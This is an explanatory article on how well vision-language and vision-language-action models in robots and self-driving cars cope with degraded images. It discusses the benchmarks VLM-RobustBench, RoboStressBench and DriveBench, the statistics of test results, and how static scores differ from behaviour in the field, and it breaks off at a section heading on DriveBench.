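# Robustness of vision-language models in robots and vehicles: why static benchmarks fall short

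## How robots and vehicles use vision-language models, and what a benchmark score measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer the question "Is the light red?" about a photograph of a road junction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes similar input, usually camera frames and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", but its output moves a robot or steers a vehicle. Developers usually build a VLA on a VLM, so the VLM's weaknesses tend to reappear in the VLA.

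Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when conditions change, such as when the sun is low, the lens gets dirty or someone knocks the camera. Most published scores for vision-language models come from clean, fixed test material, but the people who buy, insure or regulate a machine want to know how it will behave in a factory or on a wet road. How useful a score is to them depends on what the model does in the machine and what kind of test produced the score.

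### From image to text, and from image to movement

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a typical VLM as having three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its content. A bridge network converts those lists into the format that the third part, a large language model, uses to represent words. The language model receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

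This procedure does not guarantee that the answer depends on the image. A language model can complete "the traffic light ahead is" just as fluently and plausibly without an image. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer or action depends on what the image shows. A test score measures it only if the right answer is hard to guess without looking at the image.

For a VLA, Hu and colleagues write the action at time t as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is the VLM, and H is the action head, an added part that turns the VLM's internal numbers into movement. For a car, x might include six to eight camera images, distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner), a navigation command, and the car's own speed and steering angle. Some heads output the action as text or as special tokens, each of which stands for a small range of movement. Others compute a steering angle or throttle setting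 directly as a number, or score candidate paths and select the best. Diffusion heads start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. The output may be a row of waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at set moments in the next few seconds, or the steering, throttle and brake commands.

Robot arms work the same way. Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Grounding to Manipulation*, give the example of OpenVLA, an open model that joins two vision encoders to a language model with 7 billion parameters. It learned from 970,000 recorded demonstrations on real robots. A trained VLA is what roboticists call a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what the machine currently observes. After each small movement, the camera delivers a new frame and the model calculates the next action.

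Because large models are slow, many developers split the work between a large model that runs at a low rate and a small one that runs at a high rate. The humanoid-robot company Figure does this in *Helix*. The large network condenses its results into a list of numbers and passes it to the small network, which processes the same camera images at a higher frequency and sends commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. The small network also estimates how much of the task is complete, and Helix uses this estimate to determine when to stop.

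### The jobs these models do

The least risky job is answering questions about a scene. Google DeepMind (2026) added gauge reading to its VLM Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 after working with Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot. If the model misreads a pressure gauge, a wrong number goes into a log, where a person may still catch it.

VLMs are also used for planning, which is closer to motor control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a VLM that breaks a request into steps and hands each movement to a separate VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the companion VLA, which converts images and language into motor control for full humanoids and two-armed robots. The planner's mistakes therefore take physical effect through the VLA, which may carry out a wrong step without any error of its own.

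The same VLM also uses the video feed to determine when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu report that it placed video frames in the correct one of five progress bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, 57.4% of the time. It scored 91.3% on finding the moment at which something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Whether that error is acceptable depends on the task. At a pour of 30 millilitres a second, it amounts to about two tablespoons of coffee. Earlier versions judged success from still snapshots, but Hansen and Xu moved to video to catch spills and slips as they happen.

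In direct control, the model's output moves the machine, subject only to any safety checks the builder has added. Other systems mix these arrangements. In what Sui and colleagues call a modular pipeline, a small VLM only draws boxes around objects (localisation), and a separate planner uses the boxes to work out the grasp. An engineer can inspect the boxes, but an error in a box carries through to the grasp.

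Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that combines a fast component, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower VLM that interprets complicated scenes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, explains that the VLM supplies "hints" about scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site. The company considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Even an accurate benchmark score for the VLM would therefore describe only one part of the driving system.

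In factories, the models have more direct control and a much shorter track record. Google DeepMind released its newest VLA on November 10, 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports on a trial of it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In this proof of concept on working production lines, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them. A VLM kept track of the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) presents the company's newer system, which controls a whole humanoid body using camera, touch and joint data. It unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher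 in a four-minute run without human help, but this demonstration doesn't show how reliably it would work over a month of ordinary use in a home.

Errors matter more in these settings because a movement cannot be taken back. A person can reread a chatbot's sentence and discard it, but nobody reviews 200 motor commands a second. TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), a press summary of a survey of security in such systems, contrasts misinformation from a chatbot with collisions, damaged equipment or failed missions from a vehicle or an industrial robot. Even small errors can do damage. Misplacing a cup by two centimetres does not matter in a caption, but a gripper that closes two centimetres too far left may knock the cup off the table.

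### What happens to an image before the model receives it

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a traffic light 60 metres ahead. The light from the lamp goes through several steps before it becomes the model's input, and each step can lose the information the model needs.

When the sun is low behind a traffic signal, it is so much brighter than the lamp that the camera may record both as the same white. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, about a sixth of the signal's contrast remains at a car 60 metres away. Water drops and dust on the lens hide part of the view or spread bright light across it. A knock to the camera's mounting doesn't degrade the image, but it shifts everything in it. One degree of rotation shifts the apparent position of an object by about a metre at 60 metres, and by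 about a centimetre at 60 centimetres, which is enough to spoil a careful grasp.

The sensor converts light into electric charge, and photons arrive at random. The number of electrons a pixel collects varies by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has noise of 1%, and one that collects 100 has noise of 10%. This is why night images look grainy. A longer exposure collects more light, but the car travels 30 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, and nearby objects smear. With a very short exposure, the camera may capture an LED signal while it is dark, because many LEDs flicker faster than the eye can follow.

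Software then alters the frame again. Compression saves bandwidth by discarding fine detail and can leave blocky edges. Resizing often does more damage. Many models accept images 224 pixels wide, so a 1,920-pixel frame must shrink by a factor of more than eight, which reduces a traffic signal 16 pixels wide to less than two. Newer models often take larger images or cut the frame into tiles, which requires more computation.

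If 200 milliseconds pass between exposure and command, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has moved six metres, and even a correct answer from the model applies to where the car was. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of something emerging from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." Static tests rarely penalise a model for the time it takes.

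Researchers use "corruption" to mean damage to an image, such as noise, blur or compression, that leaves the scene itself unchanged. "Perturbation" is the wider term for any controlled change to a test, including a moved camera, a moved object or a reworded instruction. Other sensors can partly compensate for what cameras lose. Waymo says radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust, though it is not a neutral source because it has built its business on cars with several kinds of sensor. One question in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance is whether a car that depends on cameras can detect when they no longer provide usable images.

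### Static, open-loop and closed-loop tests

A static benchmark is a test on fixed inputs with fixed answers, in which the model's output never changes what it receives next. In a typical example, Sui and colleagues photographed household objects in clutter on a table and measured whether models could pick out a named object. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%, while a small specialist model of a kind that builders often use in modular pipelines scored 41%. The researchers chose common objects and kept lighting and camera angle nearly constant to measure only how well models match words to objects. This is sound experimental practice, but it means the 82% is only established for that lighting and angle.

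Open-loop evaluation applies the same idea to actions. The tester plays back a recorded drive, the model proposes a path for the next few seconds, and a program scores the proposal against the recording, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. Nobody carries out the proposal, so if the model steers ten centimetres too far to the right at every step, each new frame still comes from the human's well-centred car. The model loses a few points each time, but its errors never build up until the car hits the kerb. The scoring can also be too harsh, because a model that would have safely passed an obstacle on the right loses points if the human passed it on the left.

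In closed-loop evaluation, the model acts in a simulator or in the real world, and each action changes its next input. An error of ten centimetres per step adds up to a metre after ten steps. The camera then shows a view of the road that a well-driven car seldom has, so errors can compound. For robots, such a test usually produces a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task.

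Waymo uses "open-loop" a little differently, for simulations that replay recorded traffic around the car. It compares this to stepping into a video, because the other vehicles move but don't react to the car. If the car brakes, a recorded vehicle behind it won't brake in response. In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic does react, which the company considers essential for finding rare dangerous situations. Because usage varies, it is worth checking whether other road users could respond when a paper reports a closed-loop score.

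Static tests are still useful because they are inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat them exactly, and every model receives identical inputs, which is hard to arrange with real robots. If a model cannot find a screwdriver in a clear photograph, a robot that relies on it is unlikely to hand one over. It is harder to tell whether models that score higher on photographs also perform better in a robot or vehicle, and only experiments that measure both can settle this.

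A model can get the right answers without the ability a test is meant to measure by relying on a cue called a shortcut. For example, if the correct manoeuvre in a set of driving questions is "continue straight" nine times out of ten, a model that ignores the image and always gives that answer scores 90%. Shortcuts can go unnoticed for years because the score doesn't show whether a model used one. Testers find them by removing the information the model should need and checking whether the score falls.

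### Sampling error

Even a perfectly designed test has a finite number of trials, so its score is an estimate. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts are behind the reported 96% at Mercedes-Benz, as 凤凰网 notes. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, which is also 96%, the range narrows to roughly 95–97%. The company also reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, based on more than 200 laboratory tasks. These relative gains don't establish how often the robot fails, since a 100% gain could be a rise from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%.

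A system that passes every trial may still have a nonzero failure rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound: if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

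If a robot completes 500 test grasps without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on its failure rate. At 200 grasps a day in a warehouse, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to 1.2 failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure in a 30-day month, which is 6,000 grasps, the testers would need about 18,000 faultless trials. Few robotics papers come close to that number. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so 500 grasps of the same cup from the same spot on the table provide far less evidence than 500 independent trials.

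### Distribution shift

More trials reduce sampling error but don't correct for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Suppose the 500 grasps took place under ceiling lamps, but the warehouse has a west-facing window. For 5% of the working day, low sun falls on the bins and the robot drops one item in five. Even if it never fails under the lamps, its overall failure rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%, which means two failures a day. That is above the limit the test seemed to guarantee. Another 50,000 grasps under the lamps would lower the calculated limit to 0.006%, but the robot would still fail twice a day, because the limit applies only to the lighting used in the test.

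The numbers in that example are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Sui and colleagues list weaker performance on new tasks and on robot bodies outside the training data as known limits of VLAs. According to the survey that TranSpread summarises, strong laboratory results may also not transfer to noisy environments. The size of the loss depends on what changes. A model may perform almost as well in a darker room but fail completely when the camera is a few centimetres higher, and a single average over all conditions hides this difference.

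Shifts of this sort are ordinary degradation that nobody intends. An attacker deliberately searches for the change that does the most harm. *VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tests for such tampering with 296 scenarios that use misleading text in the image or impossible instructions.

In practice, researchers can measure the effect of ordinary degradation by including it in the test. They take a benchmark on which a model's score is known, change one condition by a measured amount and run the benchmark again. The simplest changes are image corruptions, which need only a computer and the original images.

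## General models on damaged images and difficult scenes: VLM-RobustBench and RoboStressBench

Researchers first used this method on image classifiers, which only have to name the main object in a photograph. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the test photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for such models. They applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged versions of each photograph. The types were three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits ImageNet-C with making synthetic corruption a standard test of robustness.

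Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each model with a fixed reference, the 2012 classifier AlexNet. For a corruption c, they added up the model's error rates E at the five severity levels s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

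A model can score well on this formula through general accuracy as well as robustness, because a model that makes few errors on clean images usually makes few on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. Classifiers hardly improved on that measure between AlexNet and ResNet, although ResNet is far more accurate.

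### How VLM-RobustBench works

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the method to VLMs. It tested 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from the nine models that answer directly. The other two write out their reasoning first. The version at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline figures.

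The questions come from two existing multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench covers everyday perception, such as comparing two objects or recognising the style of a picture. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions in subjects from pharmacy to music, with ten options each. To limit computation, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and altered only the images.

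VLM-RobustBench uses 49 image alterations, including rotation, covered areas, resizing, watermarks and borders, which ImageNet-C lacks. It applies 42 at low, medium and high settings. The other seven, such as mirroring the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off, so each model is tested under 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 conditions.

VLM-RobustBench also tested the models on every question without the image. On MMMU-Pro, the nine models averaged about 36% accuracy with the image and 24% without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. On MMBench the difference was 47 points. Damaging an image has little effect on a model that barely uses it, so MMBench is the better test of robustness to image damage. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy even rose slightly on average when the images were corrupted.

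### Visible damage and lost accuracy

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe the damage looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the four families.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL (low / medium / high) | InternVL3.5 (low / medium / high) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
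| Shot noise (grain) | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Enlargement | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |

Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. At its mildest setting, it lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, far more than the heaviest JPEG compression did for either family in the table. The largest single loss was 33.9 points, when Molmo2-8B received images enlarged sixfold. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes a picture, lowered scores by up to 28.8 points.

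However, losses of 25 points or more occurred only at the highest setting. Mild elastic distortion lowered both families' scores by less than a point, so these results don't show that any slight geometric change disables a VLM. The enlargement result is also hard to interpret. The table of settings lists factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 and mentions interpolation (computing new pixels from their neighbours), but it doesn't specify whether the enlarged picture was then shrunk back or cropped. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, but cropping a sixfold enlargement to the original size would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene, which would explain a large loss.

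Oddly, glass blur did the most harm at its mildest setting. It swaps neighbouring pixels at random and smooths the result. In the published settings, only the smoothing increases from one level to the next, and the extra smoothing may hide some of the jagged edges left by the swapping.

Saxena and colleagues chose the settings for each corruption separately, so a "low" setting of one can't be compared directly with a "high" setting of another. In a pilot study of questions about text in images, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*) adjusted 18 corruptions until each changed the picture by the same amount according to LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates how different two images look to a person. Averaged over six VLMs, pixelation still removed 46% of the original accuracy, glass blur 45% and elastic distortion 31%, against 6% for darkening and 4% for fog.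 Mismatched settings therefore don't fully explain the differences between corruptions. However, the pilot used only 100 questions, and reading is an extreme case because a few displaced pixels can turn one letter into another.

Within a single type of corruption, heavier damage usually does more harm. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Saxena and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold in 30% of cases, but many of the losses involved are smaller than a percentage point. If a corruption changes whether 3% of 869 answers are right, the standard error of the loss is about 0.6 points, so chance could produce some of these reversals. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash's success rate when exploring household devices fell from 55.0% to 51.9%,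 40.9% and 38.5% as the images it received were blurred more heavily.

In robot testing, a severity level is meaningful only for the type of corruption it describes. A robot that passes a test with heavily compressed images may still fail when its camera cover is slightly scratched.

### Why patches might make models fragile

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the vision encoder cuts an image into patches, typically squares 14 or 16 pixels wide. During training, the encoder learns which patterns inside a patch go with which objects. Darkening the image multiplies all the pixel values in a patch by a similar factor, so edges keep their position and shape, and the encoder can still recognise them from the contrast between their two sides.

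Glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels. A straight edge becomes jagged, or part of it crosses into the next patch. Both patches then contain patterns that were rare in the encoder's training data, and the numbers the encoder passes to the language model may no longer resemble those for the original object, such as a cup handle or a road sign. The language model has no access to the pixels, so it relies on the encoder's output.

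This is a hypothesis, and some results fit it poorly. Solarisation, which inverts only the brightest pixels and moves none, was the second most harmful corruption at the low setting for most models. Strong grain lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and Qwen3-VL's by only 5.1, although both process images in patches. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* offers another possible cause, that many vision models rely heavily on fine texture, which blur removes. It also suggests that models that cut a large image into tiles at several scales may recover some of the detail that a fixed-size encoder loses. An experiment that swapped pixels only within patches, and then only across their borders, would help separate these explanations.

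Some of the simplest alterations can change the right answer. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the image makes the stored answer wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The same applies to questions about colour after the colours are inverted. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues treat these drops as signs of fragility, but without a count of the affected questions, it is impossible to tell how much of each drop comes from the models' errors.

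### Which models did best

Saxena and colleagues also computed mCE, using Gemma-3-12B as the baseline instead of AlexNet because it had the lowest clean accuracy on MMBench. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 62.9%. On clean images, it got 9.3% of questions wrong and Gemma got 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 63%. Qwen's relative lead under corruption is therefore almost the same as on clean images, so a buyer would learn little from the mCE beyond what clean accuracy already shows.

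The number of severe failures is more informative. Saxena and colleagues counted the conditions in which a model lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy. Qwen3-VL had such losses in 3.8% of the 133 conditions with both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, while InternVL3.5-4B had them in 9.8% (13 conditions). Extra parameters didn't reliably reduce these failures, and the choice of model family mattered more.

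Letting a model reason before it answers didn't protect it either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but its largest loss was 23 points, against 9 for the direct version. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The same reasoning model had the best clean score of the 18 systems they tested, 78.2%, but kept only 62% of that accuracy under the worst corruption. Gemini-3-Flash started at 71.5% and kept 86% of its accuracy. Reasoning starts from what the model read in the picture, so a misread number carries through every later step.

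Gemini-3-Flash kept about 98% of its accuracy on average in that study, but lost 30% of its successes under strong blur in the household-device tests. The two results don't contradict each other, since the blur levels differ, but a good robustness score on documents is weak evidence of how robust a model will be when operating household devices.

### Changed answers that the average hides

Accuracy can fall by less than the share of answers that change, because some wrong answers become right. Saxena and colleagues found that corruption at low settings on MMBench turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, although these changes affected nearly 3% of answers.

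Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested such changes by making images brighter or darker by about half a photographic stop. This multiplies or divides the light by 1.4 to 1.6, a difference that is easy to overlook. They report that on multi-step physics questions, the answer changed for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.6% with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The two commercial models had both scored above 90% on the original images, so high accuracy on them didn't guarantee stable answers.

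These percentages depend on how many altered versions of an image a model receives, since each one is another chance for the answer to change. While building their benchmark, Jung and colleagues tried up to 50 random versions of an image for each type of damage. In 49% of searches on science questions, they found both a version that changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer and one that didn't. The figure was 21% on robot scenes with altered exposure, a smudged lens or motion blur.

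They attribute this to the way a VLM writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. In one robot scene, the model produced identical text for both images until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. Either wording is reasonable, but the two texts went on to recommend different actions. Such splits tend to occur where the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. The gap was less than 0.3 at 93% of splits, compared with 12% of other positions.

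This instability could matter for a robot even if average accuracy stays the same. A camera adjusts its exposure many times a minute, and a planner that picks a different next step after each adjustment may never finish its task.

### Physical causes of a poor image

Most of the corruptions described so far alter a finished image. Cheng and colleagues, for example, made fog by overlaying the whole image with semi-transparent white noise. Real fog hides a distant lorry more than a near one, which a filter that ignores distance cannot reproduce. Such a filter also cannot turn a ceramic cup into a glass one or move it behind a box.

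Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, started from the scene instead. They took their categories from the rendering equation, which computer-graphics programs use to calculate how bright a surface looks:

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) · Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) · max(0, ωᵢ · n) dωᵢ

The left side is the light that leaves a point x on a surface in the direction ωₒ, towards the camera. For every direction ωᵢ from which light can arrive, the program multiplies the incoming light Lᵢ by f, which describes how strongly the surface reflects that light towards the camera, and by a term that is largest when the light strikes the surface head-on. The integral adds up the results. The letter n is the direction the surface faces.

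Each part of the equation corresponds to something that can go wrong in a robot's workplace. The reflectance f depends on the material, Lᵢ on the lighting, ωₒ on the viewpoint, and x and n on the geometry of the scene. Wu and colleagues therefore write an image as I = F(M, V, L, G), a function of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, and divide these factors into 16 types of stress.

| Factor | Types of stress | Items |
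|---|---|---|
| Material | dark surfaces, low contrast with the background, busy texture, transparency, mirror-like reflections | 2,785 |
| Viewpoint | unusual camera angle, object cut off by the frame, very small object | 1,292 |
| Lighting | whole image too bright, part too bright, whole image too dark, part too dark | 1,753 |
| Geometry | partly hidden objects, bent or folded objects, stacks, clutter | 3,327 |

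RoboStressBench has 7,183 items, but the counts in the table add up to more because one image can have several labels. The equation describes only the light that reaches the camera, so it leaves out sensor noise, motion blur, compression and a dirty lens. VLM-RobustBench covers most of these, so the two benchmarks complement each other.

Wu and colleagues selected 2,927 difficult images from existing robotics datasets and collected another 1,660 from a stock-photo site and their own cameras. For the remaining 2,596, they used the image-editing models Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit to add one kind of stress to an ordinary image. They told the models, for example, to add clutter around an object while keeping the object fixed, or to add a patch of glare to a surface in the foreground. Six trained annotators checked that each edit looked plausible and that the question still had a valid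 answer.

About 60% of the items test localisation by asking the model to point to a named object or a free spot, or to draw a box around a target. The rest are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of an object or the next step in a task.

### The same questions before and after editing

The edited images allow the cleanest comparison in the study because the same question is asked about the original and the altered picture. Average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 family, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 and from 51.0% to 35.5% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3.6 lost the most but remained the most accurate.

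InternVL3.5 fell from 10.0% on the ordinary images to 9.9% on the edited ones, and Molmo2 fell from 12.2% to 11.5%. Both models already failed about nine in ten questions on the ordinary images, so their scores had very little room to fall, and the small drops don't show that the models are robust.

The most likely reason for such low scores is how strictly boxes were scored. Wu and colleagues accepted a model's box only if the area it shared with the correct box was at least 95% of the total area the two covered. On their scale, where the image is 1,000 units wide, a box 100 units wide passes if it is two units too far to one side but fails at three. No InternVL3.5 or Molmo2 model met that standard in more than 0.5% of cases. Molmo2-8B was right half the time when it only had to point. If most of the edited questions required boxes, the 10% scores reflect the strict scoring more than the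 models' ability to recognise objects.

The edits can also make a question unanswerable, as when a patch of glare covers the label it asks about. Wu and colleagues report no human scores for these images. Their annotators judged whether the original answer was still valid, which is easier than answering the question from the edited picture alone. Without human scores on that harder task, it is unclear how much of Qwen3.6's 24-point fall comes from the model's weakness and how much from missing evidence. A few hundred edited images and some volunteers who had never seen the originals would be enough for a first estimate.

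### Why the ranking is uncertain

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came first of 16 models on the whole benchmark, with 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 44.8%, below several open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Two features of the test may have lowered the commercial models' scores.

The first is a limit of 64 output tokens, or roughly 50 words, for every model. It could have harmed commercial models that normally reason at length before answering more than the others. If hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, some responses would have ended before the answer appeared. The limit cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.5 also scored highest of all 16 models on spatial questions, at 80.3%.

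The scores also depend on how strictly boxes are marked. When the required overlap is 0.5 instead of 0.95, GPT-5.5 gets 80.3% of its boxes right, practically the same as the small Qwen3-VL-4B. At 0.95 it gets 15.0%, against 26.6% for the Qwen model. GPT-5.5 evidently finds the objects but draws slightly less exact boxes. How much that matters depends on the robot, since a gripper with a wide opening can tolerate a box that is a few units off, but one that must pick a screw out of a tray may not.

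When each task is weighted by its number of questions, locating named targets accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's gap to the leader, and planning questions account for more than a third. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B got 68.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B got 64.2%. A nearly perfect score on images meant to be difficult suggests that the questions contain a shortcut, or that the model's training data overlaps with the public datasets that supplied many of the images. Either would inflate the overall results of the models that benefited.

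Larger models scored higher in most families. Qwen3-VL scored 43.2% with 4 billion parameters and 55.9% with 30 billion, but the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored slightly below its 4-billion-parameter version.

### Which tasks suffer from which stress

Geometry did the most harm to localisation and to questions about spatial relations. This is plausible, since a model cannot easily draw a box around a cup half hidden by a kettle. Stacked objects were the hardest type for every Qwen model and for both commercial ones, with scores between 17% and 28%. In planning, several models lost more from awkward materials or viewpoints than from geometry. Poor lighting affected some models' answers about the state of an object, such as whether a drawer is open.

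These comparisons are weaker than the paired test because each type of stress has its own images and questions. If most of the stacked scenes required exact boxes, their low scores would partly reflect how answers are scored. The pattern is still useful for deciding what to test. The operator of a warehouse that stores goods in piles has more reason to worry about localisation than the average over all 16 stress types would suggest.

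### Correcting the image first

Wu and colleagues also built StressDART, a system that tries to repair difficult images before the model answers. A VLM first names the main problem, such as darkness or a very small target. An image editor then applies a matching correction, such as brightening the picture or zooming in. Finally, the VLM answers the question using both the original and the corrected image.

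With Qwen3-VL-4B as the VLM, StressDART raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. The corrected image alone gave 48.9%, so including the original made almost no difference. The gain is modest, and Qwen3-VL-8B reaches 49.7% without any correction. Part of the gain may also be specific to this benchmark, because StressDART repairs images with Qwen-Image-Edit, which also made some of the difficult images and may be good at reversing its own changes.

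Computing time is a larger obstacle for a robot. The corrections took about 150 hours on high-end graphics processors. Even if all 7,183 images went through the editor once, that averages 75 seconds of processor time per image, and a moving robot's picture would be long out of date by then. Editing can also be unsafe, because the editor fills in dark or hidden areas with whatever looks likely and may draw a clear path where the camera recorded only shadow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some corrections changed the relevant evidence and turned right answers into wrong ones, and they warn against treating StressDART as a complete safety mechanism.

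Jung and colleagues adjust the model's internal state rather than the image. They collect pairs of original and slightly damaged images that produce different answers, and find the directions in which the internal state shifted. When the model gives two tokens similar probabilities, their method weakens the part of the internal state that lies in those directions. On robot scenes with a smudged lens, it restored 66% of Qwen3-VL-8B's changed answers and preserved 94% of the answers that had been stable. It adds only about 8% to the computation. But because the method aims for stability, it restores the original answer even when that answer was wrong. It also needs separate preparation for each model, dataset and type of damage, so an engineer must know in advance what kind of damage to expect.

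### Newer models and moving machines

There appear to be no published RoboStressBench results for models released since June 2026. The most recent of these experiments, by Jung and colleagues in September, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released in the first half of the year. Newer models may do considerably better, particularly if their developers trained them on damaged images, but nobody has shown this on either benchmark.

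Both benchmarks also score a single answer about a still image. A robot with a camera on its wrist could move to look behind the kettle, which would remove some of the viewpoint and geometry problems in RoboStressBench. It could also reach for the wrong place and knock the kettle over. Similar changes have been tested closer to real use, with driving questions in DriveBench and simulated robot arms in LIBERO-Plus.

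## DriveBench: driving questions answered without looking at the road

A model can pass a test of robustness to image damage by ignoring the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that several models came close to doing this on driving questions. The team released their benchmark, DriveBench, in January 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV later that year.

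DriveBench takes its questions from DriveLM, a widely used set of questions and answers about nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments, each recorded by six cameras, and made 15 damaged versions of every image. With the clean originals, this gives 19,200 images (200 × 6 × 16). The damage simulates weather and lighting, water or dirt on the lens, failed cameras, motion blur and transmission errors. A final test uses completely black images, which brings the number of settings to 17.

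The benchmark has 20,498 question-answer pairs, of which 1,261 are ordinary driving questions. The rest mention the damage or ask about it. The driving questions cover perception (such as whether a car is turning), prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and the car's own behaviour (its steering and speed). The 12 models were GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose VLMs, and two VLMs trained on driving data, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins.

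### The same scores with a black image

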